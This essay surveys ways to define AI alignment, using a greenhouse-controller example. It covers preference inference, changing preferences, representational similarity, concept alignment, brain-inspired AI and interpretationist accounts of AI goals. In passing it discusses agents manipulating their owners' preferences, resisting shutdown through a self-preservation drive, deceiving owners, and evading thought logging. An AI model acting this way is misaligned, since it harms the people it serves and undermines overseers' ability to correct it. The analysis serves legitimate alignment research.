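Watching the owners for longer might not supply that missing connection, because they have never had the chance to turn down a poison that no greenhouse could produce until now. Wentworth notes that people's choices give no evidence of how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect. This is part of what de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalization problem: people care about much more than they can show by acting, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

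### One record, opposite preferences

Even if somebody solved the pointers problem and the controller knew exactly which tomatoes were safe, it would still have to work out whether the owners want them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what people want.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). The paper's first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes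 one line, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward it is given.

A second construction is more troubling. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function R as p would respond to −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so someone who competently pursues R behaves exactly like someone who wants −R but systematically acts against it.

For example, an owner has laboratory reports on ten crates of tomatoes. She keeps the six clean ones and throws away the four contaminated ones. At least three explanations fit every choice she made:

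| Reward for keeping a clean crate | Reward for keeping a contaminated crate | Reward for throwing a crate away | How the owner chooses | What the controller should grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | takes the option with the highest reward | clean fruit |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | takes the option with the lowest reward | contaminated fruit |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | keeps clean crates and discards the rest from habit | anything |

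Observing a thousand more crates wouldn't help, since all three explanations predict the same choices. Asking her wouldn't help by itself either, because an owner who wanted poison and always acted against her own wishes would say she wanted clean fruit.

Allowing for random error doesn't remove the problem. Researchers often use Boltzmann rationality, a model in which the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(βU). Here U is the option's expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves βU unchanged, so every predicted probability stays the same. Researchers get sensible answers from the model by requiring β to be zero or positive. This amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they want, which is surely right but isn't derived from a record of their choices.

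This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell identified, in which many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. An observer can reduce that ambiguity by watching a person who acts optimally in a range of environments. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the preferences remain undetermined even though the observer already knows the environment and the person's complete policy. They also apply an earlier result that, whatever policy the agent follows, some reward function would make its regret (the reward it loses by not following the best policy) at least half the worst possible regret.

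Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, (−p, −R) is provably about as simple as (p, R), because the two programs differ only by two changes of sign. They also conjecture, from qualitative arguments, that the habit explanation may be even simpler than the true one. A true account of human planning has to include the size of every bias, while the habit explanation only has to include the behaviour. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

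People infer each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Designers can build such assumptions into an agent. For example, the assumption that people would rather not be poisoned is enough to rule out the second row of the table.

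Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general assumption called resource rationality, which treats many human errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention. For example, acting from habit saves the effort of planning. An owner who carefully reads ten laboratory reports and then picks the worst option every time saves no effort, so an agent that assumes resource rationality would consider such an owner very unlikely. A related approach explains biases as optimal in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this approach would be extremely difficult to carry out and that it confuses human goals with what evolution selected for.

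The theorem shows that designers have to assume something about people, which is less damaging than it first appears because some of the most important assumptions are obvious. The subtler ones are harder to get right, because designers can't tell from behavioural data whether they have mistaken a bias for a preference. Even to write an obvious assumption such as "people would rather not be poisoned" into the greenhouse controller, designers would still need a way to identify poison in the controller's own representation of the world.

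### Preferences without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a perfectly known set of preferences would be the wrong target. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. People construct their preferences from values such as health, beauty and honesty. In their model, a person evaluates the options under each relevant value, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. A record of choices includes the decision but leaves out the values and the weighing that led to it.

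The missing reasons matter most when the options are new, because an agent with unfamiliar actions will often separate features that used to occur together. Suppose the owners have always chosen red tomatoes over green ones. They might care about ripeness, or about how the fruit looks on a market stall. With a traditional grower the difference didn't matter, because the red tomatoes were the ripe ones. But if the controller found a way to redden unripe fruit with its lamps, the difference would matter a great deal, and the owners' past choices wouldn't show which one they cared about.

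People also can't always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two, yet not be indifferent either. If they were indifferent, adding a hundred pounds to one option should make them prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this situation, because it gives each option a number, and the person must then either be indifferent or prefer the option with the higher number.

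A defender could weaken the definition so that an aligned agent never chooses an option when the person prefers another available one, and leaves the remaining choices to the person. That seems workable for immigration, but it would be less workable for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead replace preferences as the target with norms for the agent's role. They accept that maximising a reward function can be appropriate in narrow settings such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. Growing tomatoes may be such a setting, if the owners are willing to trade each thing they care about against the others.

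### Preferences that the agent changes

The cooperative game keeps θ fixed, which assumes that people's preferences don't change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an agent could handle some changes by aiming at what the person would want if better informed. For example, owners who stop wanting a variety of tomato because they have learned that it makes people ill are better informed than before. But people also develop new tastes, take up new ways of life and adapt to bad circumstances, and these changes don't necessarily make their preferences better informed.

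Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that AI systems help create the preferences they are supposed to serve. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values, with every layer subject to change. Even measuring a preference can alter it. In a classic experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent mortality rate. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their original preference was weak or uncertain.

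That finding is a problem for agents whose actions are unfamiliar to people. People probably have the weakest preferences about options they have never encountered, so the way an agent presents such options could largely determine what they come to want. Most of the evidence Kanwal and Tran collect is about people, tools and media in general, so it makes this influence plausible but doesn't show how strong it will be for any particular AI system.

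An agent that maximises preference satisfaction may also have an incentive to change those preferences. Russell describes how recommendation algorithms that maximise clicks can learn to make their users more predictable, and he lists the same danger among the open problems for his own approach. Suppose the owners rate sweet tomatoes at 10 and bland ones at 4, but the controller can reliably grow only bland ones. If it made the fruit slightly blander each season, the owners might get used to the taste and eventually rate bland tomatoes at 9. The harvest would then be worth 9 by their final preferences but only 4 by their original ones.

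When people's preferences change, the definition has to specify which ones count. If the original preferences count, the controller will keep serving tastes that its owners have outgrown for good reasons. If the final preferences count, the controller gains by manipulating what its owners prefer. Averaging over a person's life requires deciding how much weight each period deserves, and we can't use the person's preferences to decide because those are what changed.

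Kanwal and Tran would apply alignment to the way a system changes people's values. A system should influence people only in ways that keep the development of their values coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and acceptable to them on reflection. This list is sensible, but adopting it means giving up the idea that satisfying preferences is enough, because somebody has to judge which influences are acceptable. People's own reflection can't fully settle this, since owners who have slowly grown used to bland tomatoes may sincerely endorse the change.

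### If the owners hired a gardener

Some of these problems would remain if a human gardener replaced the greenhouse controller, so they apply to any agent and don't come from the difference between agent and person. The gardener couldn't rank options that the owners themselves can't compare, and she could get the owners used to bland fruit. Strictly speaking, she also couldn't prove from their behaviour that they don't secretly want to be poisoned. Manipulation does become more dangerous, however, when an agent has greater power to influence people.

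The gardener, however, would have little trouble with the pointers problem. She eats tomatoes and has been ill before, so "safe to eat" means much the same to her as it does to the owners. She also shares their assumptions about what people usually want, whereas a controller has those assumptions only if its designers build them in. The owners can judge most of her proposals, so she has good reason to ask before trying something new. Other growers have already done most of what she can do to a tomato, so the owners have had a chance to form preferences about it.

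All these advantages shrink as an agent becomes less like the gardener. A preference-based definition doesn't require the agent to act like a human, but an agent that learns preferences by watching people needs a way to connect their choices to its own world model. The gardener can do this because she shares most of the owners' concepts.

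## Representational definitions: alignment as sharing concepts

A gardener would be easier to direct than the greenhouse controller because she already has the owners' concepts, so perhaps the definition of alignment should include shared concepts. On a strong version of this idea, an agent is aligned with people when its internal representations correspond closely enough to theirs. On a weaker version, this correspondence is necessary but not sufficient, because an agent that has it might still want the wrong things.

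Much of the strong version's appeal comes from the use of the word "alignment" in two senses. Researchers in several fields use "representational alignment" to mean that two systems represent things similarly, and people can easily assume that more of it must bring more alignment in the other sense.

### Comparing two sets of representations

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. Most of the studies it surveys in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning have the same five components. The researcher chooses data, such as a set of pictures, and two systems to present them to. The researcher then measures each system, converts the measurements into embeddings (lists of numbers that stand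 in for the representations), and applies an alignment function, which produces a single score.

In 2008, Kriegeskorte and others showed monkeys and people the same pictures of common objects. They recorded the monkeys' neurons with electrodes and used a brain scanner to record activity in the corresponding region of the human brain. The two measurements have no unit in common, so the researchers couldn't subtract one from the other. Instead, they compared how much each species' brain activity differed from one picture to another, and found similar patterns.

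Muttenthaler and colleagues distinguish three aims: measuring how similar two systems' representations are, bridging the representations by mapping them into a shared space, and making them more similar by changing one of the systems. In the greenhouse, an engineer might measure whether the controller's 200 numbers separate tomatoes the way the owners do, fit a function from those numbers to the owners' categories, or retrain the controller so that its numbers better match those categories.

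The monkey study used representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each system, the researcher calculates the distance between the representations of every pair of objects. These distances form the system's dissimilarity matrix. The score is the correlation between the two matrices, so the systems need nothing in common except the list of objects.

Suppose the objects are a ripe tomato, a green tomato and a contaminated tomato. An owner represents the ripe one as (0, 0), the green one as (3, 0) and the contaminated one as (3, 4). The controller represents them, in the same order, as (10, 10, 10), (10, 16, 10) and (18, 16, 10). The owner can't interpret the controller's numbers, but we can still compare the distances between tomatoes in the two representations.

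| Pair | Owner's distance | Controller's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe and green | 3 | 6 |
| Ripe and contaminated | 5 | 10 |
| Green and contaminated | 4 | 8 |

The owner's distances average 4 and differ from that average by −1, 1 and 0. The controller's average 8 and differ from it by −2, 2 and 0. The Pearson correlation is the sum of the products of the paired differences, which is 4, divided by the square root of the product of the two sets' sums of squares, √(2 × 8), which is also 4. The score is therefore 1, the highest possible. If the controller's sensors missed the contamination, its distances might be 5, 1 and 5, because the contaminated tomato would seem almost the same as the ripe one. The score would then be −0.87.

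Real studies use far more than three objects. Many correlate only the order of the distances, and three distances have just six possible orders, so two unrelated agents would match perfectly about one time in six. A hundred objects give 4,950 distances, which makes a perfect match by chance far less likely. Nobody can read an owner's numbers directly, so cognitive scientists often ask people how similar they find each pair and infer the numbers from the answers.

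The score depends heavily on which objects the researcher picks. If every red tomato in the set is ripe, an agent that tracks only colour will be indistinguishable from a person who thinks about ripeness. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn of a similar problem with photographs, where an object's shape and texture usually go together.

Whether two systems count as aligned also depends on the alignment function. In one example, a system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, while another does the reverse. Both represent exactly the same information. Linear regression, which tests how well one system's activity predicts the other's, would count them as identical, but RSA would count them as very different.

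Most measures also give more weight to large differences between representations than to small ones. This related weakness matters more for safety, because an agent may rely heavily on a signal that barely changes its internal numbers. Suppose one of the controller's 200 numbers tracked residue and governed the disinfectant valve, but varied little. An engineer could delete that number and hardly change the RSA score.

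Some researchers doubt that intelligent systems need representations, and explain behaviour by the constant interaction between a system and its surroundings. Muttenthaler and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a system's internal responses are representations insofar as they play that role in its behaviour. Under the strong definition, an agent with no such responses could not be aligned, however well it behaved.

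### Identical concepts, opposite goals

A worse problem for the strong version is that two agents can represent things by the same features and still value them in opposite ways. Suppose a gardener and a poisoner both represent every tomato s by two features, ripeness and residue, written φ(s). Each values a tomato by a weighted sum of its features, U(s) = w · φ(s). The gardener's weights, w, are 1 for ripeness and −3 for residue, while the poisoner's are −w, or −1 and 3.

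| Tomato | Features (ripeness, residue) | Gardener's utility | Poisoner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe and clean | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Green and clean | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ripe with residue | (1, 1) | −2 | 2 |

Since φ is the same for both, every distance between tomatoes is also the same, and RSA, like any other measure that compares only their features, gives them a perfect score. But for any two tomatoes s and t, the gardener's utilities differ by w · (φ(s) − φ(t)) and the poisoner's by the negative of that, so whenever the gardener prefers s to t, the poisoner prefers t to s.

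RSA would still miss the conflict if U were added to the list of features, on the grounds that an agent's values are among the things it represents. The gardener's utilities for the clean ripe tomato and the one with residue are 1 and −2, and the poisoner's are −1 and 2. Both pairs are 3 apart, and a distance has no sign, so the matrix doesn't show the conflict. Another measure could detect it by comparing the signs, but that would mean comparing what the two agents want, as a preference-based definition already does.

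Macaques are a less artificial example. Their brains separate pictures of objects in much the same way as human brains do, but nobody concludes from this that macaques share human values.

Agents can also behave identically while representing things differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare such agents to two methods of sorting a list. Bubblesort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Quicksort splits the list around a chosen item and then sorts each part. Both produce the same list through different intermediate steps. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs.

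A programmer can prove that both sorting methods will sort every possible list, but nobody has a comparable proof for two greenhouse controllers. Without one, a difference between their internal numbers might be the only early sign that they will use a new valve differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that a system's initial representations constrain what it will learn to do. They therefore recommend comparing representations to find the causes of misbehaviour, alongside more direct methods of correcting it.

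### What an agent has no way to value

If different representations can produce the same behaviour, an agent can behave well without representing the world as humans do. A controller with no representation of poison will still deliver safe fruit if its valves carry only clean water. But an agent's representations might need to correspond to human ones in some way for it to want what people want.

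Suppose φ leaves out residue, so that a clean ripe tomato and a contaminated one have exactly the same features. Then w · φ is the same for both, and training that adjusts only the weights can't make the agent prefer the clean one. A more complicated function of φ wouldn't help, because equal inputs give equal outputs. This is the best reply to the example of the gardener and the poisoner. Shared concepts make the right values expressible in terms that the agent can use, although they don't give the agent those values.

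But this argument requires less than the weaker version claims. The agent's features must differ between the two tomatoes, but not necessarily in the way a human's would. A controller with one number that tracks disinfectant could value a low concentration of it, even if the other 199 numbers had no human equivalent and its RSA score was close to zero. So the agent has to register the differences that people care about, and an overall similarity score is a poor guide to whether it does. Work on "natural latents", variables that quite different agents might all have reason to use, is relevant to how often agents will register those differences without help.

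People communicate using concepts that only partly match. Thompson and others compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages and found that words for numbers and kinship matched most closely, while words for natural kinds and common actions matched much less. Muttenthaler and colleagues report this result and also cite evidence that mismatched word meanings predict communication failures. In another study, a speaker's and a listener's brain activity aligned only when the listener understood the speaker. These findings support the weaker version as a claim about communication. They also mean that no single set of human representations exists for an agent to match, so anyone making an agent's concepts more human has to choose which humans to copy.

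### Inferring what someone wants when they see less

An agent can also go wrong by assuming that a person is using concepts that they aren't. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes she knows about the lane might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her, when in fact she hasn't noticed the lane.

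People simplify tasks so that they can plan with limited attention. Rane and colleagues call such a simplified view a construal. Let T be the true dynamics of a task, meaning the probability of each next state after each action, and let T̃ be the dynamics as the person construes them. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer rewards from behaviour, takes a record of behaviour ζ and estimates how probable each reward function R is, assuming that the person planned with T. The method that Rane and colleagues propose infers the reward and the construal together:

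P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The last term is how plausible each combination of reward and construal was before any behaviour was observed. The term before it is the probability of the observed behaviour given that combination. The observer calculates it by multiplying together the probabilities that a person with that reward and construal would choose each recorded action.

Rane and colleagues tested this method in simulated mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blocks. Most squares in a block are solid, but some, called notches, let a walker through. Some simulated walkers know this, while others treat the whole block as an obstacle. The mazes stand for a city in which Alice wants coffee from her favourite bakery, which is in an enclosed courtyard. She goes to a fast-food restaurant instead because she doesn't realise she could reach the bakery by cutting through an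 unlocked building.

Two construals and two preferences make four kinds of walker, and each kind walked through three mazes. The difficult case is a walker who prefers pink but ignores notches. She can reach the pink goal in only one maze, so she goes to yellow in the other two.

An example with invented numbers shows how the joint method handles her. Suppose a walker who thinks she can reach both goals goes to her preferred one with probability 0.9, and a walker who thinks pink is out of reach always goes to yellow. Suppose also that the four kinds of walker are equally likely beforehand.

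| Walker | Probability of going to pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, knows about notches | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers yellow, knows about notches | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, ignores notches | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, ignores notches | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes everyone knows about notches can use only the top two rows, and so gives a preference for pink a probability of 0.009 / 0.09, or 10%. An observer who considers all four rows gives it 0.909 / 1.09, or about 83%.

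The simulations showed the same pattern. In the difficult case, the joint method correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, while the method that inferred only rewards wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that she preferred yellow. When the walkers understood notches, the two methods did about equally well.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that she could walk through notches and whether she preferred pink. In the difficult case, 70% of participants identified the preference correctly, well above chance. In each of the other three cases, 98% or 99% did. Across the four cases, people's judgments of the walkers' preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the reward-only method's.

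Each of those correlations rests on only four data points. Participants were also told in the instructions that a walker might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a goal could then seem inaccessible. So the experiment shows that most people can reason about someone else's construal once they know what that person might have missed. It is weaker evidence that they would think of the possibility unprompted.

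Rane and colleagues also estimate how much an agent can lose by ignoring a construal, using a bound from earlier work by Viano and others:

gap ≤ γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²

The gap is the difference in total reward on the true task between the policy an agent learns when it models the construal and the policy it learns when it doesn't. The discount γ makes each step count for less than the one before it. R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step. The mismatch d is the total difference in probability between T̃ and T over all possible next states, at the step where they differ most.

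With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 9. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the total discounted reward is at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the bound allows a gap of 9 out of a possible 10. A mismatch of 0.1 is small. It could arise if a door always opens but the person believes it sticks one time in twenty, because the probabilities of getting through and of staying put are then each off by 0.05.

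This is an upper bound on the loss, and typical losses may be far smaller. The bound is also uninformative when the mismatch is large. If someone thinks a notch is solid, d = 2, the largest possible value, and at the same discount the bound would be 180 on a scale that ends at 10. The simulations therefore support the claim that ignoring construals does harm in the mazes better than the formula does.

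All of this concerns an observer that misjudges a human's concepts, which is a much milder problem than an observer whose own concepts are radically foreign. The observer and the walker share a grid and a set of actions, and the walker's view is a simplified version of the truth. The researchers also knew in advance which feature a walker might overlook, and wrote both views into the observer. They acknowledge that a hand-coded model like this would not be enough in real settings. The greenhouse controller, whose world model may not include eaters, might have no suitable construals to choose between.

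### Representations before values

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* argues for aligning representations before values because people can't properly call an agent's output desirable if they are judging only its surface. They also need to know what the agent was trying to estimate, how it represented the situation and which errors it treated as serious.

Someone considering a question in bioethics might first ask what she would want for her own family, then what would be consistent with existing institutions, and then what idea of a human being the question assumes. She may rate the same answer differently depending on which of these questions she has in mind. Training on human preferences treats her as having a single set of preferences, so these differences look like inconsistency.

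The proposal's goal is "processability, not agreement". Each party should be able to use the other's representations within its own world model, but their representations need not be identical. An AI system should also show what a translation loses. The suggested measure of this loss is the information the original representation carries about something minus the information the translation carries about it. If the controller distinguishes four equally likely levels of residue, it has 2 bits of information about the residue. If it then reports the lower two levels as "safe" and the upper two as "unsafe", the owners receive 1 bit and lose the other. They may not need the lost bit to decide whether to eat the fruit, but they would need it to decide how urgently to repair the valve.

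Putting representations first makes sense when people and a model have little in common, but it isn't always necessary. The paper accepts that preference training works when the two already share enough of a representation.

### Building agents that are less foreign

Designers could make human and artificial minds more alike instead of translating between very different ones. Minai recommends building AGI agents that resemble animals in their architecture, information processing, representations and drives. People and agents could then form better theories of mind, or working ideas of what the other perceives, believes and wants. He expects this to make agents easier to instruct and correct.

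Minai also wants to change when agents learn values. Developers now usually train a model on huge amounts of data and teach it acceptable conduct afterwards, which he likens to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He suspects that this leaves harmful tendencies beneath superficial good behaviour. In his alternative, developmental value learning, an agent learns values in stages, each suited to what it can perceive and do at the time. A child, for example, learns not to throw tantrums before facing an adult's choices, and the early lesson constrains those later choices. Minai hopes to embed values so deeply that an agent would find violating them mentally intolerable.

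A greenhouse controller might begin with one water valve and a few plants, and get more equipment only after it had learned to keep the plants healthy. That could give it useful habits, but it would learn to avoid poisoning people only if some stage included a sensor or signal that distinguished poisonous fruit from safe fruit. Minai supports his proposal with examples from humans and pets, and it isn't clear how much of their development depends on inborn traits that an artificial agent would lack. He admits that even deeply embedded values may fail under stress or through toxic influences, as they do in people.

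Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review more direct ways of borrowing from the brain. Humans appeal to them as a model because they cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and cooperate. Some of the proposals would reproduce the brain as a whole. Researchers might simulate its neurons in detail, or train a model on recordings of brain activity and behaviour and then give it a virtual body. Other proposals borrow something narrower:

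- fine-tuning AI systems on brain data, to bring their representations closer to human ones;
- inferring the reward functions that the brain seems to optimise;
- repeating parts of evolution as a training curriculum, to build in safety guardrails;
- copying the robustness of human and animal senses.

Fine-tuning on brain data mainly changes φ, the features an agent uses, while inferring the brain's reward functions concerns w, the weights the agent puts on those features. The example of the gardener and the poisoner shows why progress on features alone wouldn't be enough.

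An obvious objection is that the proposals may not be feasible. Mineault and colleagues describe many of them as embryonic, and expect detailed brain simulation to be many years away and computationally very inefficient. Minai, who shares their general aim, calls the methods "rather ambitious". He thinks detailed models are becoming feasible for fruit flies but will be prohibitively difficult to scale up even to rodents. He would borrow more abstract ideas from animals' brains and from how animals develop and evolve.

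There is also a limit to how human-like a useful agent can be. People would want an agent to run a continent's power grid because it could observe and do things that no person can. Minai himself lists exceptional abilities among the attributes a useful AGI agent needs. If he is right that an agent's body shapes how it divides up the world, a grid agent with a brain-like architecture would still come to represent the world differently from people, because it would sense voltages and operate switches.

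Even a successful copy of a human mind might not be safe. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these faults. Copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi wouldn't guarantee safety either, because the copy might get some physical detail wrong or have different experiences, and even identical twins can lead very different lives. Minai's approach carries a similar risk. He thinks any generally intelligent agent needs a drive for self-preservation, and that such basic drives give rise to others, including the drive to seek dominance. People could easily understand why such an agent resisted being switched off, but they might still be unable to stop it.

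Mineault and colleagues would therefore copy selectively, keeping features such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind while avoiding known faults. That is clearly better than copying everything. But to choose well, a designer would need to know which properties of the brain are critical for safety, and Mineault and colleagues say this is very difficult to forecast. Some useful abilities also can't be separated from their dangers. An agent with a good theory of mind would be better both at working out what its owners want and at deceiving them.

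## Interpretation-based accounts: whether an unfamiliar agent has goals humans can state

An agent can set out to deceive its owners only if it wants something. The gardener and the poisoner clearly wanted things, because the example gave each of them a list of weights. The greenhouse controller has no such list, only 200 numbers, some valves and lamps, and a history. It isn't obvious which facts about these would make it true that the controller wants clean fruit.

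Interpretationists hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation attributes to it. An alignment claim then depends on what makes one interpretation better than another. If two interpretations of the controller are equally good and only one includes a desire for clean fruit, the question of whether the controller wants clean fruit has no answer.

### What a bat wants

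Most bats navigate by shrieking and listening for the echoes, and no human sense works like that. *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 2024; first published in 1974) argues that people therefore can't know what a bat's experience is like for the bat. Someone who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does.

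But Nagel thinks people can ascribe general types of experience to bats from their structure and behaviour, such as hunger, fear and a kind of three-dimensional perception. People don't need to know how the echo feels to see that a bat swerving after a moth wants to eat it. He also allows that people could ascribe intentional states (states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires) to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. So the owners can ask what goals the controller has without settling whether it is conscious.

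Nagel also imagines a Martian scientist with no understanding of sight, who could understand rainbows as physical phenomena but could never grasp the human concept of a rainbow. In the same way, an engineer might work out what the controller is tracking in the root water without learning to think about it as the controller does. This helps only with goals about things people can detect and describe. Nagel believes there are facts that no human language can express, and nobody could state a goal about such a fact.

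### Starting from scratch

People mostly learn what others believe and want by asking them. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on interpretability, points out that this works only if the other party is honest, has a language and divides up the world in roughly the same way. Radical interpretation is the problem of working out what someone believes, wants and means without assuming any of these three things.

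Donald Davidson named the problem "radical interpretation" in 1973. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), which Chalmers describes as a rough draft, compares versions of the problem that give the interpreter different evidence. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour. David Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, gave his interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl and stated the task as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." Chalmers adds a version for AI that starts from computational facts. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The interpreter may also use relevant facts about the network's surroundings.

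Someone who had only the record of controllers A and B from before the disinfectant valve would have to attribute the same goals to both. Lewis's interpreter could also look inside them for whatever would later make A, but not B, hold back the large dose. Lewis admitted that nobody could do this for Karl. With an AI system, engineers can know nearly all the algorithmic facts, so they have the evidence, even if they don't yet know how to solve for the rest.

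An interpreter who has only behaviour to go on can't begin without an assumption. If a stranger makes the same sound whenever it rains, the sound might mean "it's raining", or it might mean "it's sunny" and the stranger is always wrong about the weather. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that most of what a speaker holds true is true, which rules out the second reading.

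### Rabbits and the intentional stance

A charitable interpreter may still end up with more than one answer. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but only after translating the stranger's word for "same", and that word could be translated in a way that makes the answer fit "undetached rabbit part" too. Quine's conclusion, known as the indeterminacy of translation, is that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

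Quine's indeterminacy thesis is a stronger claim than Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences, because they allow that the person has definite preferences. It is also less worrying for safety than it sounds. Suppose one interpreter thinks the controller wants clean tomatoes, and another thinks it wants undetached parts of clean tomatoes. If both interpretations fit everything the controller is disposed to do, they give the same predictions about what it will do with any valve. If two interpretations give different predictions about the disinfectant valve, at least one is wrong about a disposition that nobody has observed yet, so this is not indeterminacy in Quine's sense.

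Daniel Dennett's test of whether a system has beliefs and desires is whether an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by taking what he called the intentional stance towards it. The observer treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe in its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, a chess player can often guess a program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, whereas nobody predicts the move from the voltages in the program's chips. On Dennett's view, a system that passes this test really does have beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of.

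That makes the intentional stance attractive for strange agents, because it doesn't require them to resemble people internally. The difficulty is deciding what the agent ought to want. If the owners assume that controller B wants what they built it to want, they will predict its conduct perfectly for two years. They can revise their interpretation as soon as a prediction fails, but by then the fruit they eat will already contain the residue.

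### Concepts without attitudes

An engineer who can inspect a model's internals may still fail to identify its goals. Much interpretability research tries to find the concepts a model is using. Chalmers argues that this is not enough, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses, isn't enough either. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, or may have one as its goal. Philosophers call states such as belief and desire propositional attitudes, because they are attitudes to a proposition.

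Even for a thermostat, a list of the temperatures it represents isn't enough to predict what it will do. Suppose it holds the numbers 60 and 70. If 60 is its reading of the room and 70 is its target, it turns the heating on. If the two are swapped, it leaves the heating off, though it still represents the same temperatures.

Few people would say that a thermostat has beliefs. Chalmers therefore proposes looking for generalised propositional attitudes, which widen the usual notion in two ways. The attitudes can include models, goals and probabilities that don't require a mind. Their objects needn't be structured like sentences, so a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings also counts. He expects researchers to refine these categories as they learn more about AI systems, and accepts that they may drop ordinary notions of belief and desire.

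Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system records an AI's most important attitudes as they change. In a game of chess, the log might show the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square would win, and then the goal of moving it there. Some entries might not be expressible in any existing language, and he suggests that people would need new notation to capture them, perhaps imperfectly.

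To fill in such a log, a researcher needs principles for deciding what an internal state represents. Chalmers finds two such principles in most theories. Under an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Under a use principle, it represents what the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. The controller's 61st number, for example, correlates with the owners flushing the tanks. An engineer could test its use by raising it artificially and watching the valves. If the controller reacted as it would to a real flush, the engineer would have stronger evidence that the number represents flushing than the correlation alone provides.

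Goals are harder to find than beliefs. Researchers can train a classifier, called a probe, to tell from a network's activity whether a proposition is true, but they need examples for which they already know the answer, such as the position of a piece on a board. To train a probe for goals, they would need independent knowledge of the system's goals. When Chalmers reviewed the main methods in early 2025, he found none that reliably revealed goals. The reasoning that some models write out sometimes includes goals, but it is often an inaccurate account of their internal processing. Chalmers also warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade attempts to log its thoughts.

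### Could a goal be impossible to translate?

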